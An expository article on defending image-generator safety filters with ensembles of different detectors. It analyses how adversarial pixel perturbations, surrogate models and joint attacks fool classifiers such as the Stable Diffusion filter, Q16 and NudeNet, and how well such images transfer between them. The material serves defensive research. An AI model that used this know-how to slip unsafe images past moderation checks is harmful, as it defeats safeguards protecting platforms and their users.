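# Ensembles of different detectors as a defense for generated-image safety checks

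## What output checkers do and how an altered image can fool them

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion and DALL·E turn a written prompt into a picture. Many services that run them use an output checker, a classifier that examines the finished image before the user sees it and blocks it if it looks unsafe. Output checkers make mistakes, and someone who wants an unsafe image to pass can deliberately cause one by changing the image too slightly for a person to notice. One possible defense is to run several different kinds of checkers and combine their results into one decision. Such a set is called a heterogeneous ensemble, and each checker in it is a member.

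Whether a second, different checker stops an image that fooled the first depends on how the attacker made the image. If the attacker made it against only one checker, the second stops it unless the attack transfers, meaning that the image also fools a detector it was not made for. In a joint attack, the attacker makes the image against all the ensemble's members together. Stopping the first kind of attack is no evidence that an ensemble can stop the second.

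### From prompt to verdict

The safety filter of Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a convenient example because its code is public. Its developers did not document it, but *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works, based on the source code. After the generator makes an image, a second model, CLIP, converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image. OpenAI trained CLIP on about 400 million pairs of images and captions, so that similar images have embeddings that are close together, and an image's embedding is close to that of a text describing it. The filter compares the new embedding with 17 stored ones, each representing an unsafe concept, using cosine similarity, which is high when two embeddings point in nearly the same direction. If the similarity to any concept exceeds that concept's own threshold, the user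 gets a black square; otherwise, the user gets the image.

The filter also has three "special care" concepts. An image close to one of them is not blocked for that alone, but the thresholds for the other 17 concepts are lowered. (Some papers give the total as 20 concepts.) The developers had published only the embeddings, not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered nearly all of the words and found that the 17 concepts concern nudity and sex, while the three special ones concern depictions of children. Violence is not on the list, so the filter lets it through.

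A stricter threshold lowers the miss rate (the share of unsafe images let through) but raises the false-positive rate (the share of safe images blocked), so where to set it depends on which error one prefers. *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* (Boykis, 2022) quotes a comment in the filter's code that a stronger filter blocks more harmless images. Some false positives come from oddities of the embedding. When Rando and colleagues asked for images of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the filter blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures, but it blocked none when the prompt used other names.

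### The main designs

Other checkers also encode the image, score it and compare the score with a threshold, but they compute the score differently. Many train a small component on top of CLIP. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, built one called Q16 to help researchers document what their image datasets contain. Q16 compares an image's CLIP embedding with two text embeddings, one for acceptable and one for inappropriate content, and picks the nearer. Training started from the embeddings of ordinary sentences and adjusted them using pictures from the Socio-Moral Image Database, which contains 2,941 images that people rated for moral content.

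The same paper helps explain why CLIP became such a common starting point. ResNet50, an older convolutional network, reached at most 85.0% accuracy on these pictures after standard pre-training. The ResNet50 version of CLIP reached 90.6%, and a transformer version reached 96.3%.

A checker built on CLIP also needs very few labeled examples. *Unsafe Diffusion* (2023) introduced MultiHeaded, a set of five small classifiers on an unchanged copy of CLIP, for sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political images. Its training set was 60% of a collection of 800 labeled generated images, far too few to train a whole vision network from scratch. The NSFW detector from LAION, the organization behind several large public image datasets, is also a small network that takes a CLIP embedding and gives a score between 0 (safe) and 1. NVIDIA still offers it in a tool for filtering training data.

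NudeNet does not use CLIP. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested seven other checkers alongside a version of NudeNet that is an Xception convolutional network trained on roughly 160,000 automatically labeled images. Current releases of Bedapudi's *NudeNet* instead contain detectors based on another network, YOLOv8, which draw boxes around parts of the body and give each box a score and one of 18 labels. Results for the old classifier may not hold for these releases.

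The newest design is the vision-language judge, a model that takes an image and a written question or policy and answers in text whether the image is unsafe. *FVH-Bench* (2026) gave four such judges (ShieldGemma 2, Shieldstral, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL) the same policy, covering ten areas of risk. An operator can rewrite the policy without retraining anything. For example, SafeGuard-VL, the judge in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), decides whether an image complies with whatever policy comes with it. However, these judges are somewhat sensitive to wording. When Qu and colleagues gave GPT-4V three versions of their question, its F1 score (from 0 to 1, lowered by both misses and false alarms) ranged from 0.61 to 0.71.

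None of these checkers is close to perfect on unaltered images. For *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two people labeled 400 generated images and settled their disagreements. The Stable Diffusion filter matched their labels on 59.0% of the images, MultiHeaded on 73.5% and OpenAI's Moderation API on 89.2%. Judges can also be very weak on particular kinds of content. In the *SingGuard* (2026) tests, which gave the models only the images, LlamaGuard3-Vision had an F1 score of 0.0025 on weapons, compared with 0.87 for Gemini 3 Pro. A second checker may therefore catch an image simply because it is better at that kind of content, and experiments on altered images need to separate this effect from any benefit of its being different from the first checker.

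### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is one that somebody has altered on purpose, often invisibly, so that a classifier misjudges it. Qu and colleagues give the usual definition. Take an image x with the correct label y, and a classifier with parameters θ. The loss L measures how wrong the classifier's output is. The attacker looks for the change Δx that makes

L(θ, x + Δx, y)

as large as possible, while no pixel value may move by more than a small amount ε, the perturbation budget. Qu and colleagues set ε to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.5 of the 255 brightness steps in each color channel. Another common budget, 8/255, is about three times as large.

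Very small changes to an image can fool a classifier because they all push it toward error. A color image of 512 by 512 pixels holds 786,432 brightness values. For each one, the gradient of the loss shows whether raising or lowering it slightly would increase the classifier's error, and the effects of hundreds of thousands of tiny changes add up. Random noise isn't directed this way, and in the *UnsafeBench* tests, noise within the same limit changed almost none of the five conventional classifiers' decisions. The strongest gradient-based attack changed nearly all of them.

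A safety check is breached only when it judges an unsafe image to be safe. Many experiments instead report robust accuracy, the share of images still judged correctly after an attack, which can combine this error with the opposite one, a safe image judged unsafe. Qu and colleagues started from images that each classifier had judged correctly, and they altered the safe ones to make the classifier call them unsafe. Subtracting their robust accuracy from one therefore does not give the rate at which unsafe images pass as safe.

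### What the attacker knows

The difficulty of fooling the checkers depends on what the attacker knows and can inspect. The weakest attacker is unaware of the defense and alters the image to fool one known checker, when the operator has quietly added another. A somewhat stronger attacker knows that hidden checkers exist but cannot inspect them, and so practices on surrogates, which are inspectable models used in place of the hidden ones. Good surrogates are easy to find because the Stable Diffusion filter, Q16 and NudeNet are all public. An operator who builds an ensemble from public checkers should assume that the attacker has copies of them.

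An attacker who can query the system also learns whether it released or blocked each image. An ensemble normally gives only that single answer, without showing which detector flagged the image. Both this attacker and one who uses a surrogate have black-box access to the target. A white-box attacker has the detector's internals, including its gradients. The *UnsafeBench* attacks are white-box attacks on one classifier at a time. Qu and colleagues had to leave out GPT-4V because OpenAI does not provide its gradients, so the results do not show how well it would have withstood the attacks.

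An adaptive attacker knows how the defense works, including the rule that combines the detectors' verdicts, and designs the attack to beat it. Adaptive attackers can have different levels of access, from every gradient to only yes-or-no answers. They are the most important attackers to consider for an ensemble, because each detector may be public and the operator hopes that the combination is hard to beat.

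The labels "black-box" and "white-box" are not always used consistently. *SteerDiff* (2024), a paper on making generators themselves safer, distinguishes black-box attacks, which reword prompts, from white-box attacks, which use a model's gradients, but lists the same three attacks under both headings. It is safer to check what the attacker could see and change in each experiment than to rely on the label.

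### Altered pixels and real generators

Most experiments let the attacker change the pixels of the finished image directly. The user of a hosted generator cannot do that, because the final check happens before the user receives the image. According to the safety documentation for OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, released in April 2026, classifiers first screen the request, and a multimodal model then monitors the generator's inputs and outputs. *ChatGPT Images 2.5* has the same arrangement. Its monitor checks all text and images that the user supplies, then checks the final image before the user sees it.

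Such a user controls only the prompt and any input images. Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) worked under this restriction in *From Seed to Harvest*, with 27,650 prompts and more than 138,000 resulting images. The user can choose among the images a generator produces, which gives much coarser control than adjusting each brightness value. The user can alter the pixels of an input image as finely as any experimenter, so the research applies fairly directly to the check on inputs. But the generator then makes a new image, and a fine alteration of the input may not carry over to it.

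Direct alteration is a more realistic attack on uploads. A person who posts a picture to a platform controls every pixel that the platform's checker receives, whether the picture came from a camera or a generator. Someone who runs an open generator at home does not need to fool the filter, since they can switch it off. The pixel experiments thus describe a real threat to platforms and to input checks, but they probably overstate what a user can do against the output check of a hosted generator.

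### Three ways in which checkers can differ

Architecture is the layout of the network, such as a convolutional network like Xception or a transformer like most versions of CLIP. Training data means the images and labels a checker learned from. For most checkers, this includes a huge collection used to pre-train the underlying model and a small one used to adapt it. The embedding space is the system of coordinates in which a model places images. It depends on the architecture, data and training method, so changing any of these normally changes the space. The table lists six of the checkers that Qu and colleagues tested.

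| Checker | What encodes the image | Data used beyond pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion filter | CLIP | None; a fixed list of concepts |
| Q16 | CLIP | Real-world images rated for moral content |
| MultiHeaded | CLIP | Generated images |
| LAION NSFW detector | CLIP | Real-world images from a LAION dataset |
| NudeNet (older classifier) | Xception | Real-world images, labeled automatically |
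| LLaVA (vision-language judge) | CLIP, followed by a language model | Images with instructions and answers |

Five of the six checkers use CLIP, although their names do not show it. This overlap matters because a small classifier on top of CLIP receives only the embedding. If an altered image fools one such classifier, the alteration must have changed the embedding, and a second checker that uses the same copy of CLIP receives the same changed embedding. The second checker may still flag the image if its decision boundary is different, but it has no other information about the picture. The problem is milder when checkers use different versions of CLIP, because their embeddings differ even though the versions were trained on the same image-text pairs.

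NudeNet and Q16, the pair that researchers most often combine, differ in all three respects. *ShieldCLIP* (2026) uses both to label generated images and counts an image as unsafe if either one flags it. But the two are paired for coverage, with NudeNet checking for nudity and Q16 for violence and other disturbing content. Qu and colleagues list sexual content as outside Q16's range, and the figures from Quaye and colleagues fit this. NudeNet flagged 36% of the images from their sexual prompts and Q16 only 6%, although no one checked by hand how many of those flags were right. If an attacker alters a nude picture until NudeNet passes it, Q16 would probably have passed even the original. An ensemble can stop that picture only if a second member also covers nudity.

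## Combining several verdicts into one decision

Ensembles of NudeNet and Q16 usually follow the any-flag rule, which blocks an image if at least one member flags it. An operator could instead take a majority vote, average the members' scores, train another model to combine them, or pick one member at random for each image. The choice affects how many unsafe images pass, how many harmless ones the system blocks, and how many members an attacker has to fool.

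### Error rates under each rule

Suppose that member i misses a share mᵢ of unsafe images and wrongly flags a share fᵢ of safe ones. Suppose also that the members err independently, so that an error by one makes an error by another neither more nor less likely. Under the any-flag rule, an unsafe image passes only if every member misses it, and the joint miss rate is

m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ.

A safe image gets through only if no member flags it, so the joint false-positive rate is

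1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ).

Three members that each miss 10% of unsafe images would together miss 0.1%. But if each also flags 2% of safe images, the ensemble blocks 5.9% of them. To get back to 2%, the operator would have to loosen each member until it flagged only about 0.67% of safe images, and each would then miss more unsafe ones. Comparing an ensemble with a single checker is therefore fair only when both have the same overall false-positive rate. Otherwise, some of the ensemble's advantage may come from being stricter, which a single checker could also be.

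A majority vote blocks far fewer harmless images. With the same three members, only 0.12% of safe images get two or more false flags. An unsafe image passes if at least two members miss it, which happens for 3m²(1 − m) + m³, or 2.8%, of unsafe images. However, an attacker now needs to fool only two members. Voting also works badly when members cover different content. If only one of the three detects nudity, the other two will outvote it on most nude pictures.

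Averaging takes into account how confident each member is, which a vote ignores. The scores first need a common scale, since a cosine similarity, a probability and a judge's written answer are not comparable. However, one member's confident mistake can cancel another's correct flag. For example, with a threshold of 0.5, one member might score two unsafe images 0.05 and 0.60, while a second scores them 0.60 and 0.05. Each member flags one of the images, so the any-flag rule would block both, but both averages are 0.325, so averaging lets both pass.

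A trained combiner takes the members' scores as input and learns from labeled images how much weight to give each one. It could learn, for instance, that a low score from Q16 is poor evidence that a picture contains no nudity. But it learns these weights from ordinary images, so if one member was the most reliable on those and received most of the weight, an attacker may need to fool only that member.

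| Rule | Miss rate | False-positive rate | What an attacker must achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-flag | 0.1% | 5.9% | Fool all three members |
| Majority vote | 2.8% | 0.12% | Fool two members |
| One member at random | 10% | 2% | Fool the member that chance picks |
| Averaged scores | Depends on the scores | Depends on the threshold | Bring the average below the threshold |
| Trained combiner | Depends on the training | Depends on the threshold | Bring the combined score below the threshold |

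The figures are for three independent members that each miss 10% of unsafe images and flag 2% of safe ones.

### When members miss the same images

Real checkers do not err independently, because some pictures are hard for all of them. For two members with the same miss rate m, whose misses have correlation ρ, the joint miss rate under the any-flag rule is

m² + ρm(1 − m).

The first term is the rate for independent members, and the second is the covariance of their misses. If each member misses 10%, the pair misses 1% when ρ is 0, 5.5% when ρ is 0.5, and 10% when ρ is 1. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the reduction in misses that an independent second member would provide. Correlation between false positives instead lowers the number of safe images blocked, because more of the false flags fall on the same images. Two members that each flag 2% of safe images together block 4.0% if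 independent, but 3.0% at a correlation of 0.5.

Asking one model the same question in several ways produces an ensemble of nearly identical members. When Qu and colleagues took a majority vote over GPT-4V's answers to their three wordings, the overall F1 score was 0.709, about the same as with the best wording alone.

Very different checkers can also miss the same images. On hateful images, Qu and colleagues measured a miss rate of 30.6% for Q16 and 14.4% for GPT-4V. If these misses were independent, 4.4% of hateful images would get past both. The researchers found 58 hateful images that both models missed, some of them showing neo-Nazi tattoos or a well-known antisemitic caricature. These misses seem to cluster around symbols that neither model flags as hateful, and a third checker with the same gap would not help. Combining the two would also produce many false positives. GPT-4V flagged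 42.5% of the safe images in this category and Q16 flagged 16.6%, so the any-flag rule would block at least 42.5% of them, and 52% if the errors were independent. These images came from searches for hateful content, so false-positive rates on everyday pictures are probably lower.

An operator could measure the correlation on a large set of images and put it into the formula. The result would hold for images like those in the set, but an attacker chooses which images to submit, and can keep generating pictures until one passes without altering any pixels. If each new unsafe picture independently has a 1% chance of getting past both detectors, 40 pictures give a 33% chance of at least one success, and that rises to 90% if each picture's chance is 5.5%.

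Measurements on unaltered images can't give an ensemble's miss rate on images that an attacker has altered. Two detectors whose misses are uncorrelated on unaltered images may both miss every image altered to fool the pair. If the attacker altered the images to fool only the first detector, that detector misses close to 100% of them, and the ensemble's miss rate is the share that also fools the second.

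### Picking one member at random

Choosing one member at random for each image ignores the other members' verdicts, but the system then runs only one member per image, and its false-positive rate is the average of the members' rates instead of something close to their sum. There is also a theoretical argument that random choice makes attacks harder.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, treated attack and defense as a game. If the attacker is penalized even slightly for attacking, the game has no stable pair of fixed strategies, because some other classifier always does better against the best attack on any fixed classifier. They proved that a suitable random mixture of two classifiers always has a lower worst-case risk than the first classifier alone. The second classifier is the best response to the best attack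 on the first, so attacks that work well on one tend to fail on the other.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, so they tested object recognition rather than safety checking. The baseline was a single classifier trained on adversarial images, a method called adversarial training. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the baseline reached a robust accuracy of 42% and the random mixture reached 55%. On unaltered pictures, the mixture's accuracy was 80%, compared with 83% for the baseline.

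Most of this gain came from a weak test. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed that the attack used in such tests targeted the average of the members' losses. The image change that raises this average most may fool neither member, even when another change of the same size would fool one. Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack for ensembles that choose a member at random and tried it on two-member ensembles built with Pinot and colleagues' method. For one network architecture on CIFAR-10, the ensemble's robust accuracy was 61.1% under the old attack and 40.7% under the new one, below the 45.7% of a single adversarially trained classifier. The ensemble also did worse than the single classifier with four other architectures and on three other image datasets. Running the old attack from ten random starting points had not exposed the problem, because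 it still targeted the average loss.

Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested three networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each network withstood about 87% of the images made against another, but choosing randomly among the three gave a robust accuracy of 43.4% under the old attack and only 14.9% under the new one. When each network is equally likely to be chosen, robust accuracy is the average share of networks that still judge an image correctly, so at 14.9% the typical image fooled two or three of them at once.

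A year later, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when random choice between two classifiers helps. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of images on which an attacker can make each classifier fail. Let P be the share on which the attacker can fool either one, but no single change fools both. Random choice beats the better classifier if and only if

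P > |η₁ − η₂|.

The best policy is then to choose each member with equal probability, which gives a risk of ½(η₁ + η₂ − P). Combining two equally robust members therefore lowers the risk whenever P is positive, but adding a much weaker member to a strong one helps little.

The same division of cases shows why the any-flag rule is safer for unsafe images. Imagine 100 of them:

- On 30, one change fools both members.
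- On 20, the attacker can fool either member but not both with the same change.
- On 10, only the first member can fail, and on another 10, only the second can.
- On the last 30, neither can.

Each member alone fails on 60 images. Random choice fails on the first 30, where one change fools both members, and on average on half of the next 40, for a total of 50. The any-flag rule fails only on the first 30. It can never miss more images than random choice, but it blocks more safe images and requires running every member.

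These figures also assume that the attacker gets a single try. An image that fools one of three equally likely members has a one-in-three chance of passing on each try, and a 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87%, chance of passing at least once in five tries. The any-flag rule blocks it every time. An operator could base the draw on the image file, so that the same file always goes to the same member, but the attacker could then get a new draw by changing one pixel.

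Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that the risk of random choice cannot exceed that of the worst member, whereas an average can do worse than every member, as in the two-image example above. With better training, random choice also gives modest gains. Four networks that they trained for it reached a robust accuracy of 52.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 48.7% for one network. An ensemble that averaged four networks' scores did equally well but needed four times the computation. Most of the improvement did not depend on the special training, since four networks trained separately from different random starting points reached 51.4%. All members of each ensemble had the same architecture, so the experiments did not test the effect of more varied members.

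### Wider coverage

A second checker often helps because it looks for something the first one ignores, a benefit unrelated to attacks. Qu and colleagues scored the common rule "unsafe if Q16 or NudeNet flags it" and got an F1 of 0.665 over the categories that the two cover. GPT-4V alone scored 0.709, although over a slightly broader set. Of the researchers' eleven categories, Q16 covers nine and NudeNet covers one more, sexual content, so the pair has only one detector for each of the ten categories it covers. In any of these categories, the other detector's miss rate is close to 100%, and multiplying by it leaves the first detector's miss rate almost unchanged.

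Of the four conventional checkers in the study that detect sexual images, the Stable Diffusion filter had the highest F1 on them (0.785), followed by MultiHeaded (0.757), LAION's detector (0.738) and NudeNet (0.624). All except NudeNet use CLIP, so an ensemble of the two highest-scoring checkers would rely on a single type of encoder.

Combining detectors trained on different data also widens coverage. On sexual content, the Stable Diffusion filter's F1 fell from 0.833 on real photographs to 0.727 on generated images, and LAION's detector and NudeNet also declined. MultiHeaded, which was trained on generated images, improved from 0.692 to 0.815. But here too, detectors with different designs shared weaknesses. Artistic nudity and pictures arranged in a grid recurred among the errors of the three that declined.

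*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* gives an example of how much a second check can find in unaltered images. On one set of prompts, OpenAI's Moderation API rated 47.3% of the images from a generator called Bagel as unsafe. 26.7% got past a separate detector of sexual content but were unsafe according to the API. The prompts also asked for violent, hateful and political images, so the API probably caught many of these because it checks for more than sexual content.

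### Disagreement between checkers

Checkers often disagree, but this doesn't necessarily mean that they are usefully diverse. The Moderation API and the Stable Diffusion filter matched human labels on 89.2% and 59.0% of the same 400 images, so they must have given opposite verdicts on at least 30% of them. Much of this disagreement comes from one checker being wrong more often. Some of it also reflects different definitions of unsafe content, on which people differ too. Qu and colleagues' annotators reached only moderate agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

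In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran four checkers on the same 10,000 generated images. The share rated unsafe ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%, depending on the checker. But when the researchers compared generators trained on data with different amounts of unsafe material, all four checkers ranked the main ones in the same order. This suggests that the checkers respond to much the same things and differ largely in strictness and coverage.

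The study also shows the effect of the any-flag rule on a large scale. The researchers ran LlamaGuard 3 Vision, ShieldGemma 2 and the Stable Diffusion filter on 7.85 million training images, nearly all of them generated, that a judge called LlavaGuard had already rated safe. At least one of the three checkers flagged 14.7% of the images, but two or more flagged only 1.0%. LlamaGuard 3 accounted for almost all of the difference, so one strict checker largely determined how many images the any-flag rule removed. LlamaGuard 3 flagged 12.8% of the generated training images but only 3.4% of a collection of real photographs, so an operator who estimates false positives from photographs could be badly wrong about a generator's output.

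All three checkers flagged 0.09% of the images, nearly 30 times the share expected if their flags were independent. This overlap does not measure shared errors, because some of these images were presumably unsafe and people had not labeled the pool.

### What developers disclose

OpenAI's safety documents show that commercial systems use several checks, though not always on the finished image. OpenAI's March 2025 account of image generation in GPT-4o describes a combination of output controls, including classifiers for child sexual abuse material and a "safety-focused reasoning monitor". For video, the *Sora 2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) lists moderation classifiers that examine prompts, output frames and transcripts of the audio. *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (OpenAI, 2025) also describes outside tools for detecting child sexual abuse material: a classifier from the nonprofit Thorn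 and blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation.

The 2026 documents emphasize a single model more. In describing how ChatGPT Images 2.5 blocks outputs, OpenAI names only the multimodal monitor. It also says that image and text classifiers have been part of its safety system since GPT-4o image generation. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a model card for a classifier of child sexual abuse images alongside the system card for ChatGPT Images 2.6.

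The Images 2.5 system blocks an image whenever the monitor finds a violation, which is consistent with an any-flag rule. The descriptions of output blocking omit how often the checks miss the same images and whether they share an encoder, so outsiders cannot use these descriptions to estimate how much protection the combination adds.

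## How far altered images transfer between different detectors

If an attacker knows only one detector in an ensemble, the ensemble's value depends on how often images altered to fool that detector also fool the others. Most measurements of this transfer come from detectors that tell AI-generated images from real ones. These detectors look for traces of a generator rather than unsafe content, but many of them share encoders such as CLIP with output checkers.

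### Images made against one detector

*RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested seven detectors of AI-generated images. Three use CLIP. O23 puts one trained layer on top of CLIP's embedding, K24 also uses the output of CLIP's inner layers, and Ch24C was trained on real images paired with a generator's reconstructions of them. The other four are convolutional. W20 and Co23 are versions of the ResNet-50 network, Ch24CN is a ConvNeXt network trained the same way as Ch24C, and Ca24 is a modified ResNet-50 that classifies an image from patches of 9 by 9 pixels.

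The researchers took 5,000 test images, 1,000 real and 1,000 from each of four generators. They altered the images to fool one detector at a time and ran them through the other six. The collection excludes unsafe images, so the test contains nothing that an output checker should block.

Their measure of success needs some care. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen generated image a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. It is 1 for a perfect detector, 0.5 for one that guesses, and 0 for one that ranks every pair the wrong way round. Eddoubi and colleagues report how far an attack lowers it, relative to its value on unaltered images:

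100 × (AUROC before − AUROC after) / AUROC before.

The percentage is the fall in a detector's AUROC, not the share of altered images that get past it. If the AUROC starts near 1, a fall of about 50% reduces the detector to guessing, and a larger fall means that it ranks most pairs of real and generated images backwards. The researchers altered both kinds of image, making generated ones look real and real ones look generated, so the figure mixes misses with false alarms. AUROC also does not depend on a threshold, so it does not give the miss rate of a detector that uses one.

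The table shows the fall, in percent, at a budget of 16/255. Each row is a set of altered images, and each column is a detector the researchers tested on them.

| Images made against | Ch24C (CLIP) | K24 (CLIP) | O23 (CLIP) | Co23 (ResNet) | W20 (ResNet) | Ch24CN (ConvNeXt) | Ca24 (patches) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ch24C | – | 95.4 | 91.6 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 46.3 | 27.8 |
| K24 | 89.3 | – | 77.6 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 52.4 | 31.8 |
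| O23 | 95.3 | 92.4 | – | 4.2 | 5.5 | 21.6 | 28.6 |
| Co23 | 7.5 | 41.4 | 9.9 | – | 99.3 | 90.8 | 59.4 |
| W20 | 2.2 | 35.2 | 7.3 | 93.3 | – | 65.9 | 56.5 |
| Ch24CN | 17.0 | 26.9 | 3.4 | 7.7 | 3.6 | – | 34.5 |
| Ca24 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 4.3 | 7.6 | 4.2 | 5.9 | – |
| The six others together | 97.6 | 94.3 | 86.5 | 87.0 | 73.5 | 78.2 | 54.7 |

Images made against one CLIP-based detector lowered the AUROC of the other two by at least 77.6%, but lowered the AUROC of Co23 and W20 by at most 5.5%. The largest of these smaller falls left W20 with an AUROC of 0.93. Whichever single detector the attacker targeted, the AUROC of at least one other detector fell by 7.5% or less, so that detector could still tell generated images from real ones nearly as well as before, which is what an operator hopes for from a heterogeneous ensemble.

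Transfer was often lopsided. Images made against Co23 lowered Ch24CN by 90.8%, but images made against Ch24CN lowered Co23 by only 7.7%. An operator therefore can't assume that transfer is similar in both directions. Detectors that share an encoder can also respond differently. O23 and K24 both use CLIP, but images made against the two ResNet detectors hardly affected O23, while they lowered K24 by 35% to 41%. O23 uses only CLIP's final embedding, whereas K24 also uses its inner layers. Perhaps those layers carry some of the fine detail that convolutional networks rely on, although the two detectors also had different training data.

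### Images made against several detectors

For the last row of the table, Eddoubi and colleagues made images against six detectors together and tested them on the seventh, which the attack had never used. These images transferred well, lowering the held-out detector's AUROC by between 54.7% and 97.6%. Co23's AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.13 and W20's from 0.99 to 0.26, although images made against CLIP-based detectors had barely affected either one.

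The held-out detectors were more familiar to the attacker than this suggests. When a CLIP-based detector was held out, the six attacked detectors included two others based on CLIP, and when a ResNet-50 detector was held out, they included the other ResNet-50 detector. For six of the seven targets, attacking a single well-chosen detector would have worked better than attacking all six together. For example, images made against Co23 alone lowered W20 by 99.3%, compared with 73.5% for the joint attack. But by attacking all six, the attacker did not need to know which one resembled the target. An operator therefore gains little by keeping one member secret if that member uses a common encoder, because the attacker can include all the common encoders.

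These results depend somewhat on the attack. At the more usual limit of 8/255, the AUROC of held-out detectors fell by an average of 70.6% with the study's main attack and 85.7% with an attack that other researchers had designed for transfer. Random noise within the same limit lowered AUROC by no more than 15.9%. JPEG compression, which many platforms apply, weakened the 16/255 attack on the CLIP-based detectors, reducing the falls to between 45% and 67%, but made little difference for most of the convolutional detectors.

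Detectors from outside the original set of seven generally held up better. Eddoubi and colleagues tested them with images made against all seven. At 16/255, the scores of four simple classifiers they had built on other encoders fell by 12.6% to 27.7%. The scores of five detectors that other groups had developed and trained fell by 20.0% to 81.1%, and three of these falls were below 25%. A small relative fall can still leave a poor detector: Effort, one of those three, started at only 0.70 and ended at 0.56, close to guessing.

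The same study includes a small test of commercial detectors, which reports the percentage of images detected rather than AUROC. Sightengine recognized 66% of 50 unaltered generated images and none of the altered versions. HIVE recognized 60% of the unaltered images and 44% of the altered versions. The sample is too small for precise estimates, but it shows that two hidden detectors can respond very differently to the same altered images.

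### Which difference matters

Eddoubi and colleagues trained the detectors O23, Co23 and W20 on the same images, but the three have different backbones, the large network that encodes the image. Images altered to fool O23 lowered the performance of the other two by only 4.2% and 5.5%. O23 and Ch24C had different training data but the same type of backbone, and images altered to fool either one lowered the other's performance by more than 90%. This suggests that a different backbone limits transfer more than different training data does.

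This comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture, because the backbones also differ in pre-training. The shared training images affected only the single layer that O23 adds on top of an unchanged CLIP, but they affected every layer of Co23 and W20. O23 also crops each image before classifying it, while the other two use the whole image. The low transfer could come from the architecture, the pre-training, the way the detectors were adapted, or a combination of these.

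Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, separated these factors much better. They trained 60 detectors to judge whether a picture of a face is authentic or manipulated, which is again a different task from spotting unsafe content. The detectors covered every combination of six backbones (three convolutional networks and three transformers), two kinds of pre-training (on general photographs or for face recognition) and five sets of training images. They then altered 2,000 manipulated faces against each detector, at a budget of 8/255, and tested the altered images on the other 59.

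They measured success as the share of manipulated faces that the target detected before the attack but accepted as authentic afterward, which is also closer to what matters for a safety check. To isolate a factor, they compared pairs of detectors that shared it with pairs that did not, holding the other factors fixed. The table gives the average increase in success, in percentage points, for two attacks. AutoAttack is a standard test of robustness, and CW-EOT is designed to make alterations that survive small shifts, rotations and noise.

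| What the two detectors share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| The same backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| The same pre-training | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| The same training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| The same broad family, but not the same backbone | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All four factors affected transfer, but their order of importance depended on the attack. Sharing a backbone mattered most under AutoAttack, while pre-training and training images mattered most under CW-EOT. An operator who varies only the factor that mattered most against one attack could therefore be exposed to another. Relying on pairing a convolutional network with a transformer also seems unwise, since the broad architecture family had a small effect under both attacks. In *RAID*, the CLIP-based and ResNet detectors also differed in pre-training, which may explain why the divide between them looked so much sharper.

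On average, an image altered to fool one of the 60 detectors also fooled another 7.2% of the time under AutoAttack and 19.5% under CW-EOT. Both attacks almost always fooled the detector they targeted. So if an attacker knew only one detector in an any-flag pair, roughly these shares of images would pass, not counting those the second detector would miss even without the attack. That is a large improvement on a single detector, which would let nearly all of them through.

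The averages look less reassuring if the attacker can try many versions of an image. Mamede and colleagues found that at least one version fooled a given target 64.5% of the time on average, even when the attacker used only detectors that had a different backbone and had not seen the target's full set of manipulated training images. By the study's definitions, the attacker has 60 to 80 versions of each image and would have to find out which one worked. The figure also covers only one target, and a single version would have to fool both detectors to pass an any-flag pair. The detectors were not very strong, with an average AUROC of about 0.75 on a mixture of manipulations, and the researchers trained each combination only once.

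#### The embedding space

Pre-training is the factor in that experiment closest to the embedding space, though the two are not the same. In *Backbone is All You Need*, Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026) provide related evidence from detectors of AI-generated images. These detectors pair an unchanged backbone with a small classifier, as many output checkers do. The researchers assumed that the attacker had a copy of the backbone but had never seen the classifier.

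This attacker fooled a CLIP-based detector on every image the detector had judged correctly, matching an attacker with full access. Success fell only to 85% when the attacker's practice classifier had learned from different images. It fell to 70% when the attacker also didn't know how the developers had varied their training images. Training the small classifier on new data therefore provides modest protection if the backbone stays the same.

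Changing the backbone helped more. Altered images transferred between detectors based on CLIP and Swin about 56% of the time, but images made against either one fooled a detector based on DINOv2 only 8% to 10% of the time. Images made against the DINOv2 detector fooled the CLIP detector 31% of the time and the Swin detector 28%. All three backbones are vision transformers, but CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, while DINOv2 learned from pictures alone. This suggests that a different embedding space can be a substantial barrier even when the broad architecture is the same. Transfer to the DINOv2 detector was low partly because that detector is hard to fool, since even an attacker with full access to it succeeded on only 62% of images.

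#### Small changes and shared methods

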